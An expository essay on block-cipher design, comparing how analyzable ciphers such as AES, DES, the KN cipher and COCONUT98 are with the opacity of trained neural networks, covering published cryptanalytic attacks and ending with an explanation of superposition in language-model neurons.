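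The Twofish team reported that Twofish had the fewest published attacks of any finalist, and believed this was because people had tried and found nothing worth publishing. Two attacks had also turned out to be wrong. Knudsen retracted one two days after presenting it at a conference, and the team withdrew the other, which was its own. The team joked that Twofish "actively repelled" attacks. But these mistakes could also mean that Twofish was hard to analyze correctly, in which case the short list of attacks is weaker evidence of its strength.

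NIST selected Rijndael without adding any rounds, although the Twofish team had asked for at least eighteen rounds. In its conclusion, NIST cited speed on many kinds of hardware, low memory use and fast key setup, but not ease of analysis. It considered all five finalists adequately secure and called any judgement of exactly how secure they were "largely guesswork". The competition therefore doesn't show that NIST chose Rijndael for its simplicity.

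The later analysis of Rijndael is better evidence. In October 2000, Steve Reid predicted on a cryptography mailing list that Rijndael would receive far more analysis than the other candidates because it was now the standard, and it did. Yet attacks on AES-128 that assume a single secret key still reach only seven of the ten rounds, as they did in 2000, apart from a 2011 attack by Bogdanov and his colleagues that is four times faster than exhaustive search.

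### Complexity without a theory

MARS's designers defended its variety of operations as insurance against unknown attacks, because if one component failed, others would remain. This can work when the designers understand the components, but complexity that nobody understands offers no such protection. The computer scientist Donald Knuth learned this in 1959 when he tried to build an exceptionally good random number generator.

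In *The Art of Computer Programming*, Knuth describes Algorithm K, which turns a ten-digit number into the next number in a sequence through thirteen steps. The first digit determines how many times to run the main part of the program, and the second determines at which step to enter it. The steps include squaring the number and keeping the middle digits, multiplying it by a constant, swapping its halves, and reducing each nonzero digit by one. Knuth wanted the program to be so complicated that nobody could tell what it did without comments.

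On its first run, the generator almost immediately reached 6065038420, a number that the algorithm maps to itself, so every later output was the same. From another starting number, it began to repeat after 7401 values, in a cycle of 3178 values.

Some repetition is inevitable, because the next number depends only on the current one and there are only 10¹⁰ possible numbers. But steps such as taking the middle of a square also send different inputs to the same output, so separate sequences merge and the generator ends up in a small set of values. If someone chose the rule completely at random from all possible rules on *m* numbers, a sequence would run on average for about

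√(π*m*/2)

values before repeating. For *m* = 10¹⁰ this is about 125,000. Algorithm K did much worse than that on both runs. Even the average would be poor, since a simple rule can run through all ten billion values:

*X* ← (*aX* + *c*) mod 10¹⁰.

This happens whenever *a* − 1 is a multiple of 20 and *c* is divisible by neither 2 nor 5, and the proof takes a page or two of number theory. The proof guarantees only the length of the sequence. With *a* = 21 and *c* = 1 the numbers follow an obvious pattern, and no rule of this kind is secure as a cipher. But a user knows exactly what the guarantee covers, whereas Knuth could learn how Algorithm K behaved only by running it. He concluded that "random numbers should not be generated with a method chosen at random."

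Running a generator for a while may not reveal the problem either. In the 1950s Nicholas Metropolis tested an older method that squares a number, takes the middle digits as the next number, and repeats. With 38-bit numbers he obtained about 750,000 values that passed statistical tests for randomness before the sequence degenerated.

### DES and its secret criteria

Knuth's generator failed by accident, but a cipher's designer could also plant a weakness deliberately. Users have to consider this mainly for parts that look arbitrary, such as the entries of an S-box.

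IBM designed DES in the early 1970s with technical advice from the NSA, and it became a US standard in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm, including its eight S-boxes, but not the reasons for the numbers in them. Many people suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let anyone who knew about it read encrypted messages. Adams and Tavares (1990) noted that some of the design criteria had still not been published.

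Coppersmith, who had helped design the DES S-boxes, finally explained their design in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He reported that the IBM team already knew about differential attacks by 1974, although Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published them only around 1990. After talks with the NSA, the team kept its design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the technique, which worked against many other ciphers.

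Coppersmith lists eight criteria for the DES S-boxes. For example, flipping any single input bit of an S-box must change at least two of its output bits. For any nonzero input difference, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs may give the same output difference, so each active S-box multiplies a trail's probability by at most 1/4. Other criteria force trails to activate at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. Over sixteen rounds that is about 26 active S-boxes, which limits a trail's probability to about 2⁻⁵¹. The argument for AES is similar, but it uses a short theorem instead of a long analysis of separate cases.

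So the unexplained numbers had made DES stronger. Biham and Shamir needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen plaintexts to attack it. They estimated that they would need only about 2²¹ if the S-boxes were chosen at random, and that changing a single entry of one S-box could reduce the number to about 2³³. A designer who filled in the tables at random, with no bad intent, would have produced a very weak cipher.

Secrecy still did damage. Other designers could not learn from DES, and Biham and Shamir wrote in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) that the many ciphers that followed it rested on "ad-hoc heuristic arguments". Differential attacks broke both the four-round and eight-round versions of one such cipher, FEAL, from the Japanese company NTT. Outsiders also could not check which attacks the DES criteria left out. One criterion requires that no single output bit of an S-box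 be close to a linear function of the inputs, but it does not cover XORs of several output bits. Matsui's linear attack of 1993 relies on such an XOR and needs about 2⁴³ known plaintexts, fewer than the differential attack needs. If the criteria had been public in 1977, someone might have noticed the gap.

By the time of the AES competition, designers expected suspicions about trapdoors and answered them in advance. Serpent's designers generated its S-boxes by a fixed procedure that started from those of DES. RC6's designers used no arbitrary numbers except well-known mathematical constants. Rijndael's S-box follows a published formula, and Twofish's designers argued that key-dependent S-boxes are a poor place to hide a trapdoor. The MARS team published the properties it had required of its S-box, and someone then showed that the S-box lacked some of them. The mistake led to no attack, but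 it could be found only because the team had published the list.

### The dispute over Simon and Speck

The NSA published Speck and a sister cipher, Simon, in 2013, and two years later proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to Ashur and Luykx in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of the Simon and Speck Block Cipher Families*, delegates deliberated for three and a half years before ISO rejected the ciphers in April 2018. Tomer Ashur had represented Belgium in the talks, and Tech Monitor quoted his complaint that the NSA "refused to motivate design choices", such as three matrices in the part of Simon that derives the round keys.

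In 2017, after strong opposition, the NSA released a document that it presented as a design rationale. Ashur and Luykx (2018) maintained in *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* that many questions were still open. Dual EC DRBG is a random number generator that the NSA designed and ISO standardized in 2005. It depended on two constants whose origin the NSA had not properly explained, and anyone who knew a secret relation between them could predict the generator's output. Delegates thus had a recent example of the risk posed by unexplained constants.

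According to a commentary from East Carolina University, Neal Ziring of the NSA replied that both ciphers had undergone years of detailed study. Academic cryptographers, attracted partly by the simplicity of the designs, had also examined them closely without breaking the full versions. In *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, Schneier (2018) doubted that the ciphers contained a backdoor. ISO's decision to reject them anyway suggests that outside analysis was not the only thing that mattered.

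The history of DES explains the refusal. The NSA and IBM knew about differential attacks about sixteen years before the public did. Outsiders can test a cipher only against the attacks they know, so their failure to break it does not rule out an attack known only to the designer. iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row* reports that experts from Germany, Japan, Israel and elsewhere feared the NSA knew of such an attack. The NSA offered to drop all but the strongest versions, which reassured people about ordinary weaknesses but did not explain the design. A full rationale would have shown how much freedom the designers had. If a stated rule leads to only one possible table, the designers could not have picked a table with a secret flaw, unless they chose the rule itself for that purpose.

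### The S-box of Kuznyechik

A rationale can also be false. Russia's standard block cipher, Kuznyechik, and hash function, Streebog, share one 8-bit S-box. The S-box's designers said they found it by a random search for tables with good properties. In *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2019), Léo Perrin showed that the table has a compact algebraic description.

Mathematicians can treat the 256 byte values as a field, a system in which one can add, multiply and divide. This field contains a smaller one with 16 elements. Multiplying the 15 nonzero elements of the smaller field by each nonzero element of the larger one divides the 255 nonzero bytes into 17 groups of 15. The S-box maps 16 of these groups to sets formed by adding a constant to the 15 elements, not by multiplying them. There are about 2¹⁶⁸⁴ reversible tables on bytes, and about 2⁸³ have a structure of Perrin's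 type, so a randomly chosen table has one with probability about 2⁻¹⁶⁰¹.

Kuznyechik's designers almost certainly built the structure into its S-box deliberately. Perrin found no attack that uses it, but he found that Streebog's linear layer works in the same field and interacts with the groups in a nontrivial way. AES's S-box also has strong algebraic structure, which cryptographers accept because Daemen and Rijmen described it from the start. Kuznyechik's designers gave an account that does not match the table, and this counts against the cipher. Outsiders could discover the mismatch because the table is small, though it took them several years.

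### Ciphers that came from training

Nobody chooses the parts of a cipher that neural networks learn, so nobody can explain them. In 2002 Ido Kanter, Wolfgang Kinzel and Eran Kanter proposed a way for two parties to agree on a secret key over a public channel by training two small networks on each other's outputs. Each party starts with secret random weights, whole numbers from −3 to 3, and the two parties repeat the following steps:

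1. Both networks receive the same public random inputs, each +1 or −1.
2. Each network has three units with about a hundred inputs each. A unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the results and takes the sign of the sum. The network's output is the product of the three signs, and each party announces this single bit.
3. Depending on the two announced bits, both parties move some of their weights one step up or down, without leaving the range.

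After a few hundred repetitions the two sets of weights match, and the parties use them as a key. With 300 weights there are about 2⁸⁴² possible keys, too many to guess. The inventors tested the scheme against an eavesdropper who ran the same kind of network and followed every announcement. That network rarely matched the parties' weights in time, and the inventors concluded that an opponent had no chance of learning the key.

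The same year, Alexander Klimov, Anton Mityagin and Adi Shamir explained in *Analysis of Neural Cryptography* that the eavesdropper's network falls behind because the two parties respond to each other, while the eavesdropper can only listen. They then broke the scheme in three ways. One attack keeps a population of simulated networks, branches them where the hidden signs are uncertain and discards those that predict the announcements badly. Another uses one network and, whenever its output is wrong, corrects the unit whose sum is closest to zero, because that unit's sign is the most likely to be mistaken. The third tracks the probability of each value for each weight. All three use facts about the scheme that the original eavesdropper did not use. Supporters responded by allowing a wider range of weights, which made the known attacks fail more often. But in 2004 a group that included Kanter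 and Kinzel described a team of cooperating attackers whose success did not decline as the range grew.

The 2016 experiment at Google that Schneier wrote about had a similar weakness. Martín Abadi and David Andersen trained three networks, which they called Alice, Bob and Eve. Alice received a 16-bit message and a 16-bit key and produced a ciphertext. Bob received the ciphertext and the key, Eve only the ciphertext, and both tried to recover the message. Eve's training minimized the number of bits she got wrong. Alice and Bob trained to minimize

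*B*/*N* + (*N*/2 − *E*)² / (*N*/2)²,

where *N* is the length of the message and *B* and *E* are the numbers of bits that Bob and Eve get wrong. The second term is smallest when Eve gets half the bits wrong, as she would by guessing. If she got all of them wrong, she could simply flip her answers. In successful runs Bob made almost no errors, while Eve got nearly eight of the sixteen bits wrong. Abadi and Andersen then trained new Eves from scratch against the finished cipher, and these did little better.

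The experiment tested whether one kind of network, called Eve and trained by gradient descent on ciphertexts alone, could learn to read the messages. Eve could not choose plaintexts, as cryptographers routinely assume an attacker can, and no person studied the cipher. David Leppik, a commenter on Schneier's post, noted that a cipher made this way has no protection against attacks that its training did not anticipate. Eve may also have failed because the network was hard to train. Protecting the messages was also an easy task, because the key was as long as the message and a one-time pad would have been enough.

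A cipher can pass general-purpose statistical tests and still be easy to break. Nechvatal and colleagues report that in NIST's tests for the AES competition, Rijndael's output looked random from the third round on. Yet an attack by Rijndael's own designers recovers the key of a four-round version with about 2⁹ chosen plaintexts and about as many operations, which takes a fraction of a second. The designers knew how the rounds fit together and looked for a particular pattern that the tests did not check.

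In 2018 Murilo Coutinho and colleagues repeated the Google experiment with a stronger Eve, who could choose two messages and had to tell which of them Alice had encrypted. The researchers also used a network simple enough that they could work out what it had learned. Under these conditions Alice and Bob learned the one-time pad, whereas with the weaker Eve they usually learned something insecure.

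## What an analyzable cipher's bounds leave out

The coverage of a security argument is the set of attacks it rules out. The trail bound for AES covers attackers who follow a single differential or linear trail and encrypt everything under one key. It does not cover attackers who use several related keys or look for patterns other than differences and linear correlations. Designers can tighten a bound without covering more attacks. In the 1990s cryptographers published two ciphers with stronger proofs against differential attack than the one for AES, and analysts broke both with methods the proofs didn't cover.

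### The KN cipher

Kaisa Nyberg and Lars Knudsen designed the KN cipher to show that a Feistel cipher like DES could provably resist differential attacks. Each round extends one 32-bit half of the 64-bit block to 33 bits, XORs in a 33-bit round key, cubes the result, drops one bit and XORs the remaining 32 bits into the other half. The cubing takes place in a field with 2³³ elements, where addition is XOR.

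The proof depends on what cubing does to a difference *a*. Because 1 + 1 = 0 in this field,

(*x* + *a*)³ + *x*³ = *ax*² + *a*²*x* + *a*³.

Setting the right-hand side equal to some output difference *b* gives a quadratic equation in *x*, which has at most two solutions. So at most two of the 2³³ inputs turn *a* into *b*, a probability of 2⁻³². Dropping a bit of the output doubles this to 2⁻³¹. Nyberg and Knudsen, in *Provable Security Against a Differential Attack*, then proved that any differential over four or more rounds has a probability of at most

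2 × (2⁻³¹)² = 2⁻⁶¹,

if the round keys are random and independent. This limit applies to the sum of all trails between two differences, which the AES trail bound does not. Only 2⁶³ pairs of plaintexts have any given difference, so an attacker would need about a quarter of them. Nyberg and Knudsen recommended at least six rounds, because a differential attack can often break two rounds more than its differential spans.

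Cubing also has a low degree. Squaring is linear in this field, since (*x* + *y*)² = *x*² + *y*². The cube is therefore a product of two linear functions, *x* and *x*², and every output bit is a sum of terms that contain at most two input bits each. This is what it means for the function to have degree 2. Each further round at most doubles the degree. Jakobsen and Knudsen, in *The Interpolation Attack on Block Ciphers* (1997), turned this into an attack on the six-round cipher:

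1. The attacker obtains the encryptions of 512 plaintexts. All have the same right half, and their left halves run through every combination of nine chosen bits.
2. With the right half fixed, the first round only XORs a constant into the left half and does not raise the degree. One half of the block after the fifth round then has degree at most 8 in the bits that vary.
3. The XOR of such a function over all 512 combinations is always zero, much as differentiating *x*⁸ nine times gives zero.
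4. The attacker guesses the last round key, undoes the last round for all 512 ciphertexts and XORs the results. The correct key gives zero, and a wrong one almost never does.

On average the attacker tries half of the 2³³ possible keys on 512 texts each, which takes about 2⁴¹ steps. Guessing the last two round keys reduces the data to 32 plaintexts but raises the work to 2⁷⁰. Jakobsen and Knudsen implemented the attack and recovered the last round key. Other analysts soon cut the work to 2¹⁴ steps and found all the round keys in 0.02 seconds on a workstation of the time.

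The proof and the attack both rely on the fact that taking a difference lowers a function's degree by one. The difference of a cube is therefore linear in the input bits, apart from a constant. A linear function takes each of its possible values equally often, so no output difference is much more likely than the others. The attack takes further differences. A second difference makes a round constant, and the ninth difference of half the state after five rounds is zero. A function of higher degree would have resisted this attack longer. Nyberg and Knudsen mentioned some in their paper, including the inverse *x*⁻¹, which later became the core of the AES S-box.

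Knudsen had already developed the general technique. His *Partial and Higher Order Differentials and Applications to the DES* (1995) described attacks of this type on ciphers presumed safe from differential attacks. The proof remained correct, and others kept using the approach behind it. Mitsuru Matsui, who invented linear attacks, built on it to design the cipher MISTY, whose descendant KASUMI encrypted calls on third-generation mobile phone networks.

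### Same trail bound, different security

Jakobsen and Knudsen also attacked a variant of the KN cipher that cubes 32-bit values directly, without adding or dropping a bit. Every step is then an addition or a multiplication in one field, so each half of the ciphertext is a polynomial in the plaintext. An attacker who knows enough points on this polynomial can reconstruct it by interpolation. For six rounds, 730 chosen plaintexts yield a formula that encrypts 2³² other plaintexts correctly, although the attacker never learns the key. Recovering the key takes 29 chosen plaintexts and about 2³⁶ steps. Even with 32 rounds, an attacker needs only about 2³² plaintexts and 2⁶³ steps.

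They then turned to SHARK, an earlier cipher by Rijmen, Daemen and colleagues. SHARK's designers had written that replacing its S-boxes with others of equal nonlinearity would leave its resistance unchanged. Jakobsen and Knudsen took them at their word and used the plain inverse *x*⁻¹, leaving out the extra linear step that SHARK applies to the S-box's output. The differential and linear properties stayed the same, but interpolation broke five rounds of the 64-bit version with about 2⁵² known plaintexts. SHARK itself was not affected. In an extreme version, where one S-box covers the whole block, any number of rounds collapses into a single fraction,

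*y* = (*x* + *a*) / (*bx* + *c*),

and four known plaintexts are enough to find its three constants. SHARK's designers had admitted to some unease about the inverse and had challenged others to find a weakness in it. Jakobsen and Knudsen answered, "Challenge taken!"

Daemen and Rijmen took interpolation attacks into account when they designed AES. In their proposal, they explained that they follow the inverse with a linear scrambling of the bits to give the S-box a complicated formula in the field. The scrambling doesn't change the trail bound, so they had to know about interpolation attacks to see a reason to include it.

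### COCONUT98

Vaudenay (2003), in *Decorrelation*, complained that research on block ciphers had "mostly advanced like a tennis game between designers and analysts", and he wanted a theory that would cover many attacks at once. His theory compares how a cipher and a random shuffling of all blocks treat a few plaintexts at a time. Vaudenay (2002), in *Introduction to Decorrelation Theory*, calls a cipher perfectly decorrelated to order 2 if any two different plaintexts are equally likely, over all keys, to give any pair of different ciphertexts. Averaged over all keys, no differential of such a cipher has a probability above the ideal, which is 1/(2⁶⁴ − 1) for 64-bit blocks.

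His cipher COCONUT98 has this property because of a single step in the middle:

*M*(*x*) = (*x* ⊕ *A*) × *B*,

where *A* and *B* are 64-bit parts of the key, *B* is not zero and the multiplication takes place in a field with 2⁶⁴ elements. Four Feistel rounds come before this step and four after it. If two inputs to *M* differ by Δ, the outputs differ by Δ × *B*. An attacker who doesn't know *B* cannot predict this difference, because it is equally likely to be any nonzero value.

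For any particular key, though, *M* always turns Δ into the same difference. Wagner, in *The Boomerang Attack* (1999), found a way to make the unknown difference occur twice and cancel itself:

1. The attacker picks two plaintexts *P* and *P*′ that differ by Δ and obtains their ciphertexts *C* and *C*′.
2. The attacker XORs a second difference ∇ into both ciphertexts and asks for the decryptions *Q* and *Q*′ of the results.
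3. The attacker checks whether *Q* and *Q*′ also differ by Δ.

Suppose that the first four rounds turn the difference between *P* and *P*′ into Δ\*. Suppose also that undoing the rest of the cipher turns ∇ into the same difference ∇\* for both pairs, (*P*, *Q*) and (*P*′, *Q*′). Then, just before *M*, the difference between *Q* and *Q*′ is

∇\* ⊕ Δ\* ⊕ ∇\* = Δ\*.

If running the first four rounds backwards turns Δ\* into Δ, the original difference returns, which gives the attack its name. The attacker never needs to know ∇\*.

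Four Feistel rounds of COCONUT98 have trails with a probability of about 2⁻⁴. Wagner's attack distinguishes the cipher from a random permutation with about 3,800 queries. It recovers the whole 256-bit key with about 2¹⁶ texts, some chosen after seeing earlier results, and work equivalent to 2³⁸ encryptions. The best conventional attack Wagner could find needed about 2⁹⁶ encryptions.

Wagner showed that a differential attack can need fewer than 1/*p* texts even if every differential of the whole cipher has probability at most *p*, contrary to what many designers had assumed. If half the cipher has a trail of probability *q*, a boomerang attack needs roughly 1/*q*⁴ texts, whatever the value of *p*. COCONUT98 was vulnerable because all its proven strength was in the middle. In AES, by contrast, any trail through either half has at least 25 active S-boxes.

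Vaudenay's theorem remained true, since it concerned only basic differential and linear attacks. He classifies attacks by the number of related texts used in each repetition. A linear attack has order 1, a differential attack order 2 and a boomerang attack order 4. Decorrelation to order 2 does not protect against every attack up to order 2. Eli Biham and two colleagues broke COCONUT98, which is decorrelated to order 2, with an order-2 attack that combines differences with linear correlations.

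Vaudenay explains why using the middle step *M* alone. For a fixed input difference, a given bit of the output difference never changes under one key, whereas in a random shuffling it changes constantly. The bit looks random when averaged over keys, but an attacker who repeats the test under one key quickly notices that it stays the same. He proved that decorrelation to order 2*d* is enough to protect against repeated attacks of order *d*, at least when the attacker chooses the groups of plaintexts independently and in advance. In 2003 he still listed the decorrelation needed to stop boomerang attacks as an open question.

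Wagner did not think decorrelation was a bad idea. He estimated that without the middle step, an ordinary differential attack would have broken COCONUT98 with about 2⁸ chosen texts, so the step roughly squared the number needed. He suggested using sixteen rounds instead of four on each side of that step, or putting a decorrelating step in every round. DFC, which Vaudenay and colleagues submitted to the AES competition, already had one in every round.

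### Does neat structure help attackers of AES?

A structure that designers can reason about easily is also one that attackers can reason about easily. The Twofish team had argued this during the AES competition, and two of its members, Niels Ferguson and Doug Whiting, returned to the point with Richard Schroeppel after AES won. Ferguson, Schroeppel and Whiting (2001), in *A Simple Algebraic Representation of Rijndael*, wrote a whole round as one short formula. Each new byte *a*′ is

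*a*′ = *k* + Σ *w*ₑ,*d* · (*a*ₑ)^(−2^*d*),

where *k* is a byte of the round key, *e* runs over the four old bytes that reach the new one, *d* runs from 0 to 7 and each *w* is a known constant. The negative exponent comes from the inverse in the S-box, and the eight powers of two come from the scrambling. Substituting the formula into itself gives a nested fraction for several rounds. After five rounds it has 32⁵ innermost terms, or about 33 million, all of the same simple form. The three concluded that the security of AES rests on a new and untested assumption, namely that nobody can solve equations of this type efficiently.

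In 2002 Nicolas Courtois and Josef Pieprzyk proposed a method for solving such equations, called XSL. They wrote the search for an AES-128 key as 8,000 quadratic equations in 1,600 unknown bits. XSL multiplies the equations by selected products of the unknowns to get many more equations. It then treats every product as a separate unknown, which makes the system linear and solvable by ordinary elimination. This works only if enough of the new equations are independent. Early estimates assumed that they were, and one caused considerable alarm by suggesting that XSL might break AES-128 with the work of about 2¹⁰⁰ encryptions.

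Nobody could check the XSL attack on AES by running it. In 2005, *An Analysis of the XSL Algorithm*, by Cid and Leurent, studied the method more systematically and found strong evidence that in its existing form it does not solve the AES equations efficiently. A better method might exist, but more than twenty years after Ferguson and colleagues published their formula for AES, nobody has used it to break the cipher.

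The attacks that did break the full cipher exploited the AES key schedule, the procedure that derives the round keys. In a related-key attack, the attacker obtains encryptions under several secret keys and knows how those keys differ. The trail bound assumes that both texts in a pair are encrypted with the same round keys. If the keys differ, each round adds a new difference, which can cancel the one already in the block and leave far fewer active S-boxes. AES-256 is especially vulnerable to related-key attacks because its key schedule spreads changes slowly.

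In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich combined this weakness with the boomerang technique. Their attack on all fourteen rounds of AES-256 uses four related keys and takes about 2⁹⁹·⁵ steps, whereas trying every key takes 2²⁵⁶. Their attack on AES-192 takes about 2¹⁷⁶ steps. They had no comparable attack on AES-128, so by this measure the version with the longest key is the weakest of the three. Well-designed systems choose each key at random, so an attacker never gets related keys, but some systems are careless. Microsoft's first Xbox console used a small cipher called TEA to check its start-up code, and hackers got past the check by using a known relation between TEA's keys.

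Against a single secret key, the best attacks on the full cipher are still versions of the 2011 attack. In its original form, that attack takes about 2¹⁸⁹·⁷ steps for 192-bit keys and 2²⁵⁴·⁴ for 256-bit keys, and later refinements have barely changed these numbers. Attacks that improve on exhaustive search by a larger factor work only on shortened versions of the cipher. In 2013 Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean broke seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 with a little under 2¹⁰⁰ each of chosen plaintexts, steps and units of memory.

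### Ciphers inside neural networks

An argument also loses its coverage when someone uses a cipher in a setting that its designers never considered. A developer might want a neural network to decrypt its own input, for example, or to check that a user has authorized a request. The obvious way to do this is to translate each operation of the cipher into layers of the network. A network can compute the XOR of an input *x* and a key bit *k* as

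*x* + *k* − 2 max(0, *x* + *k* − 1),

which gives the right answer whenever both are 0 or 1. But a network accepts any real number as *x*. If *k* is 0, the graph of this function bends at *x* = 1, and if *k* is 1, it bends at *x* = 0. An attacker who feeds in values slightly above and below 1 and watches for a bend in the output can work out the key bit. A commenter called Lozenge, under Schneier's post on the research, outlined this idea and added that an attacker who knows the key of one layer can undo it and go on to the next.

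Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Deep Neural Cryptography* that inputs other than 0 and 1 can break natural neural-network versions of block ciphers in linear time. In their experiments on full AES-128, the attack succeeded every time. The network is correct on all 2¹²⁸ blocks of bits, but infinitely many functions on real numbers agree on those blocks and differ elsewhere. A layer that rounds the input isn't a simple fix, because rounding jumps at ½ and a ReLU network can compute only continuous functions, so some inputs would always remain between 0 and 1.

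Gerault and colleagues define what it means for a neural network to implement a cipher correctly and securely, and prove that their construction meets both definitions. It works for any cryptographic function, and adds a fixed number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the size of the original. The proof covers attacks that the cipher's own bounds leave out, but only those that fit their definition of security. The paper appeared at Eurocrypt 2026, where reviewers of research code certified that they had reproduced its results. It appears to be the published version of *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks*, the preprint that Schneier discussed in February 2025, since the two abstracts describe the same attack and defence in nearly the same words.

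### Extra rounds and public scrutiny

A cipher's bounds don't cover every attack, so designers add more rounds than the bounds require. In the proposal for AES, Daemen and Rijmen wrote that they knew of no attack faster than exhaustive search on more than six rounds with a 128-bit key, and that they had added four rounds as a margin. Because two rounds mix the whole block, they described the addition as one full mixing at the beginning of the cipher and another at the end. They noted that attacks typically take a pattern that holds over some number of rounds and extend it by one or two more. An attack on ten rounds would therefore need a pattern about twice as long as an attack on six.

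Rijndael's designers added one more round for every further 32 bits of key, partly because longer keys give more room for related-key attacks. The concern was justified, but the four extra rounds of AES-256 were not enough to prevent these attacks. The margin has held up well against single-key attacks, which now reach one more round of AES-128 than they did when the cipher was proposed.

Extra rounds help only if every round makes the attack harder. In the KN cipher each round doubles the degree, so two more rounds would have raised the work in Jakobsen and Knudsen's attack from 2⁴¹ steps to 2⁸². By contrast, the version of SHARK that can be written as a single fraction is no stronger after a thousand rounds than after two. Some ciphers use nearly identical rounds, which allows a slide attack. This attack compares one encryption with another shifted by a round, and it takes the same amount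 of work however many rounds there are. AES prevents it by mixing a different constant into each round key. A designer therefore needs some idea of how an attack works to know whether more rounds will stop it.

Public scrutiny is the other safeguard, and a precise proof can make it more productive. The claim for COCONUT98 was exact enough for cryptanalysts to see where to look for weaknesses, and Vaudenay says that the cipher prompted Wagner to invent the boomerang attack. The attack then became a standard test for new ciphers.

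Designers of hash functions for zero-knowledge proofs now depend heavily on both safeguards. A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, and the work of producing one grows with the number of multiplications in the computation. AES-like operations on bits are slow to prove. A widely used alternative is Poseidon, published in 2021 by Lorenzo Grassi and colleagues, which works with numbers modulo a large prime. Its only nonlinear step raises a number to a small power, usually the fifth. Jakobsen and Knudsen had broken ciphers with very similar steps, so Poseidon's designers could not rely on differential bounds alone. They also estimated how many rounds interpolation and other algebraic attacks could break, and used more rounds than that.

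A common version of Poseidon has eight full rounds, which apply the power to all three numbers in its state, and 57 partial rounds, which apply it to only one. Its security margin consists of two of the full rounds and about 7.5% more partial rounds than the analysis requires. That margin is small compared with that of AES-128, where single-key attacks that gain more than a small factor over exhaustive search reach only seven of the ten rounds, and researchers have had far less time to attack Poseidon.

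In November 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, offered prizes for breaking versions of Poseidon with fewer rounds. In 2025 Ziyu Zhao and Jintai Ding solved several of these challenges, worth $20,000 in total, using a faster form of the interpolation attack that Jakobsen and Knudsen introduced in 1997.

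## What is opaque about a trained network

Every argument about AES, the KN cipher or COCONUT98 begins with a description that people wrote, but a trained network comes without a description of what it does. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Writers often call such networks opaque, or black boxes, which can mean any of four things. People may be unable to read the network's parts, to say what each part does, to explain why it gave a particular output, or to establish limits on what it could output on untried inputs. A system can be opaque in one of these ways and clear in another.

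### Four questions for two systems

Anyone can read the parts of AES, because the standard prints the S-box, the matrix and the rule for deriving round keys. Anyone who has a language model's weights can read those too, though OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private. A person reading one weight per second would need about 5,500 years to read all 175 billion in GPT-3, but a computer can print or change any of them immediately.

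Daemen and Rijmen could say what each part of AES does because they chose each part for a purpose. For example, they chose the entries of the MixColumns matrix to give a branch number of 5. Engineers can give a similar account of a language model's architecture, but usually not of the weights that training produces. For example, nobody can tell from a weight's value, such as 0.0173, what the model would lose without it.

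A program can replay an AES-128 encryption and list every intermediate byte, which takes 160 S-box lookups and some simple arithmetic. This list fully explains the ciphertext, and as far as anyone knows, there is no shorter explanation. If a ciphertext bit were 1 for a simple reason that involved only part of the key, an attacker could exploit it. A program can also replay a language model's arithmetic, which takes more than a hundred billion multiplications per token for GPT-3. But people who ask why a chatbot gave a certain answer want a short explanation, in terms of facts, rules and goals, that would also predict the answer to a slightly different question.

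AES differs most from a language model in the limits that hold for all outputs. Every nonzero four-round trail has at least 25 active S-boxes, and no two plaintexts share a ciphertext under the same key. Similar claims hold for language models, but they concern the form of the output. For example, a standard model's last step turns scores into probabilities, so its outputs are positive and add up to 1 for every prompt. A developer can't determine from this or any other fact about the architecture whether some prompt will make the model help a user break into a hospital's computers.

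| | AES | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Can people read its parts? | Yes | Yes, if they have the weights |
| Can they say what each part does? | Yes | Yes for the architecture, rarely for the weights |
| Can they explain one output? | Only by replaying every step | Sometimes, in part |
| Can they limit all outputs? | Yes, for some important properties | Only for simple properties of form |

The internal workings of AES are plain, but its output is supposed to show no structure. A compression program can't shorten AES ciphertext, for example, though it shrinks ordinary English to about a third of its length. A language model's output has a lot of structure, including grammar, facts and arguments, but nobody labelled the internals that produce it.

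Training produces unlabelled internals because the loss depends only on the outputs, so it does not reward a tidy arrangement of the weights over a messy one that scores equally well. Even the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in the same layer of an MLP, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. In AES, by contrast, a byte's position determines which column it enters after ShiftRows, and the proof of the 25 active S-boxes depends on that.

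### Three concepts in two neurons

One might hope to understand a network neuron by neuron, as one can understand AES S-box by S-box. Superposition, the use of the same neurons for many unrelated concepts, is a major reason why this fails. Suppose a network has to keep track of whether a text is in French, whether it mentions football and whether it concerns tax law, but has only two neurons for the purpose. In this example the neurons may also take negative values. The network can give each concept its own pair of values:

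| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Football | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tax law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The pairs, drawn as arrows, point in three directions 120 degrees apart. If a text involves several concepts, their values add up. To test for a concept, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that concept's pair, adds the two products and replaces a negative result with zero.

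A French text about cooking sets the neurons to (1, 0). The test for French gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The tests for football and tax law both give −0.5, which becomes 0, so all three answers are right. A French text about football sets the neurons to (0.5, 0.87). The tests for French and football now give 0.5 each and the test for tax law gives 0, so the network detects the right concepts but at half strength. A French text about football and tax law sets both neurons to zero, so all three tests give 0 and the network detects none of the concepts.

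Representing three concepts as a triangle of directions in two neurons works well if the concepts are rare. If each occurs independently in 1% of texts, two or more occur together in only 0.03%. A network that instead reserved one neuron for French and one for football would have no room for tax law, and would be wrong about the 1% of texts that involve it. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks on a task like this. The networks used the triangle when concepts were rare and dropped the extra concept when they were common. A network with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another.

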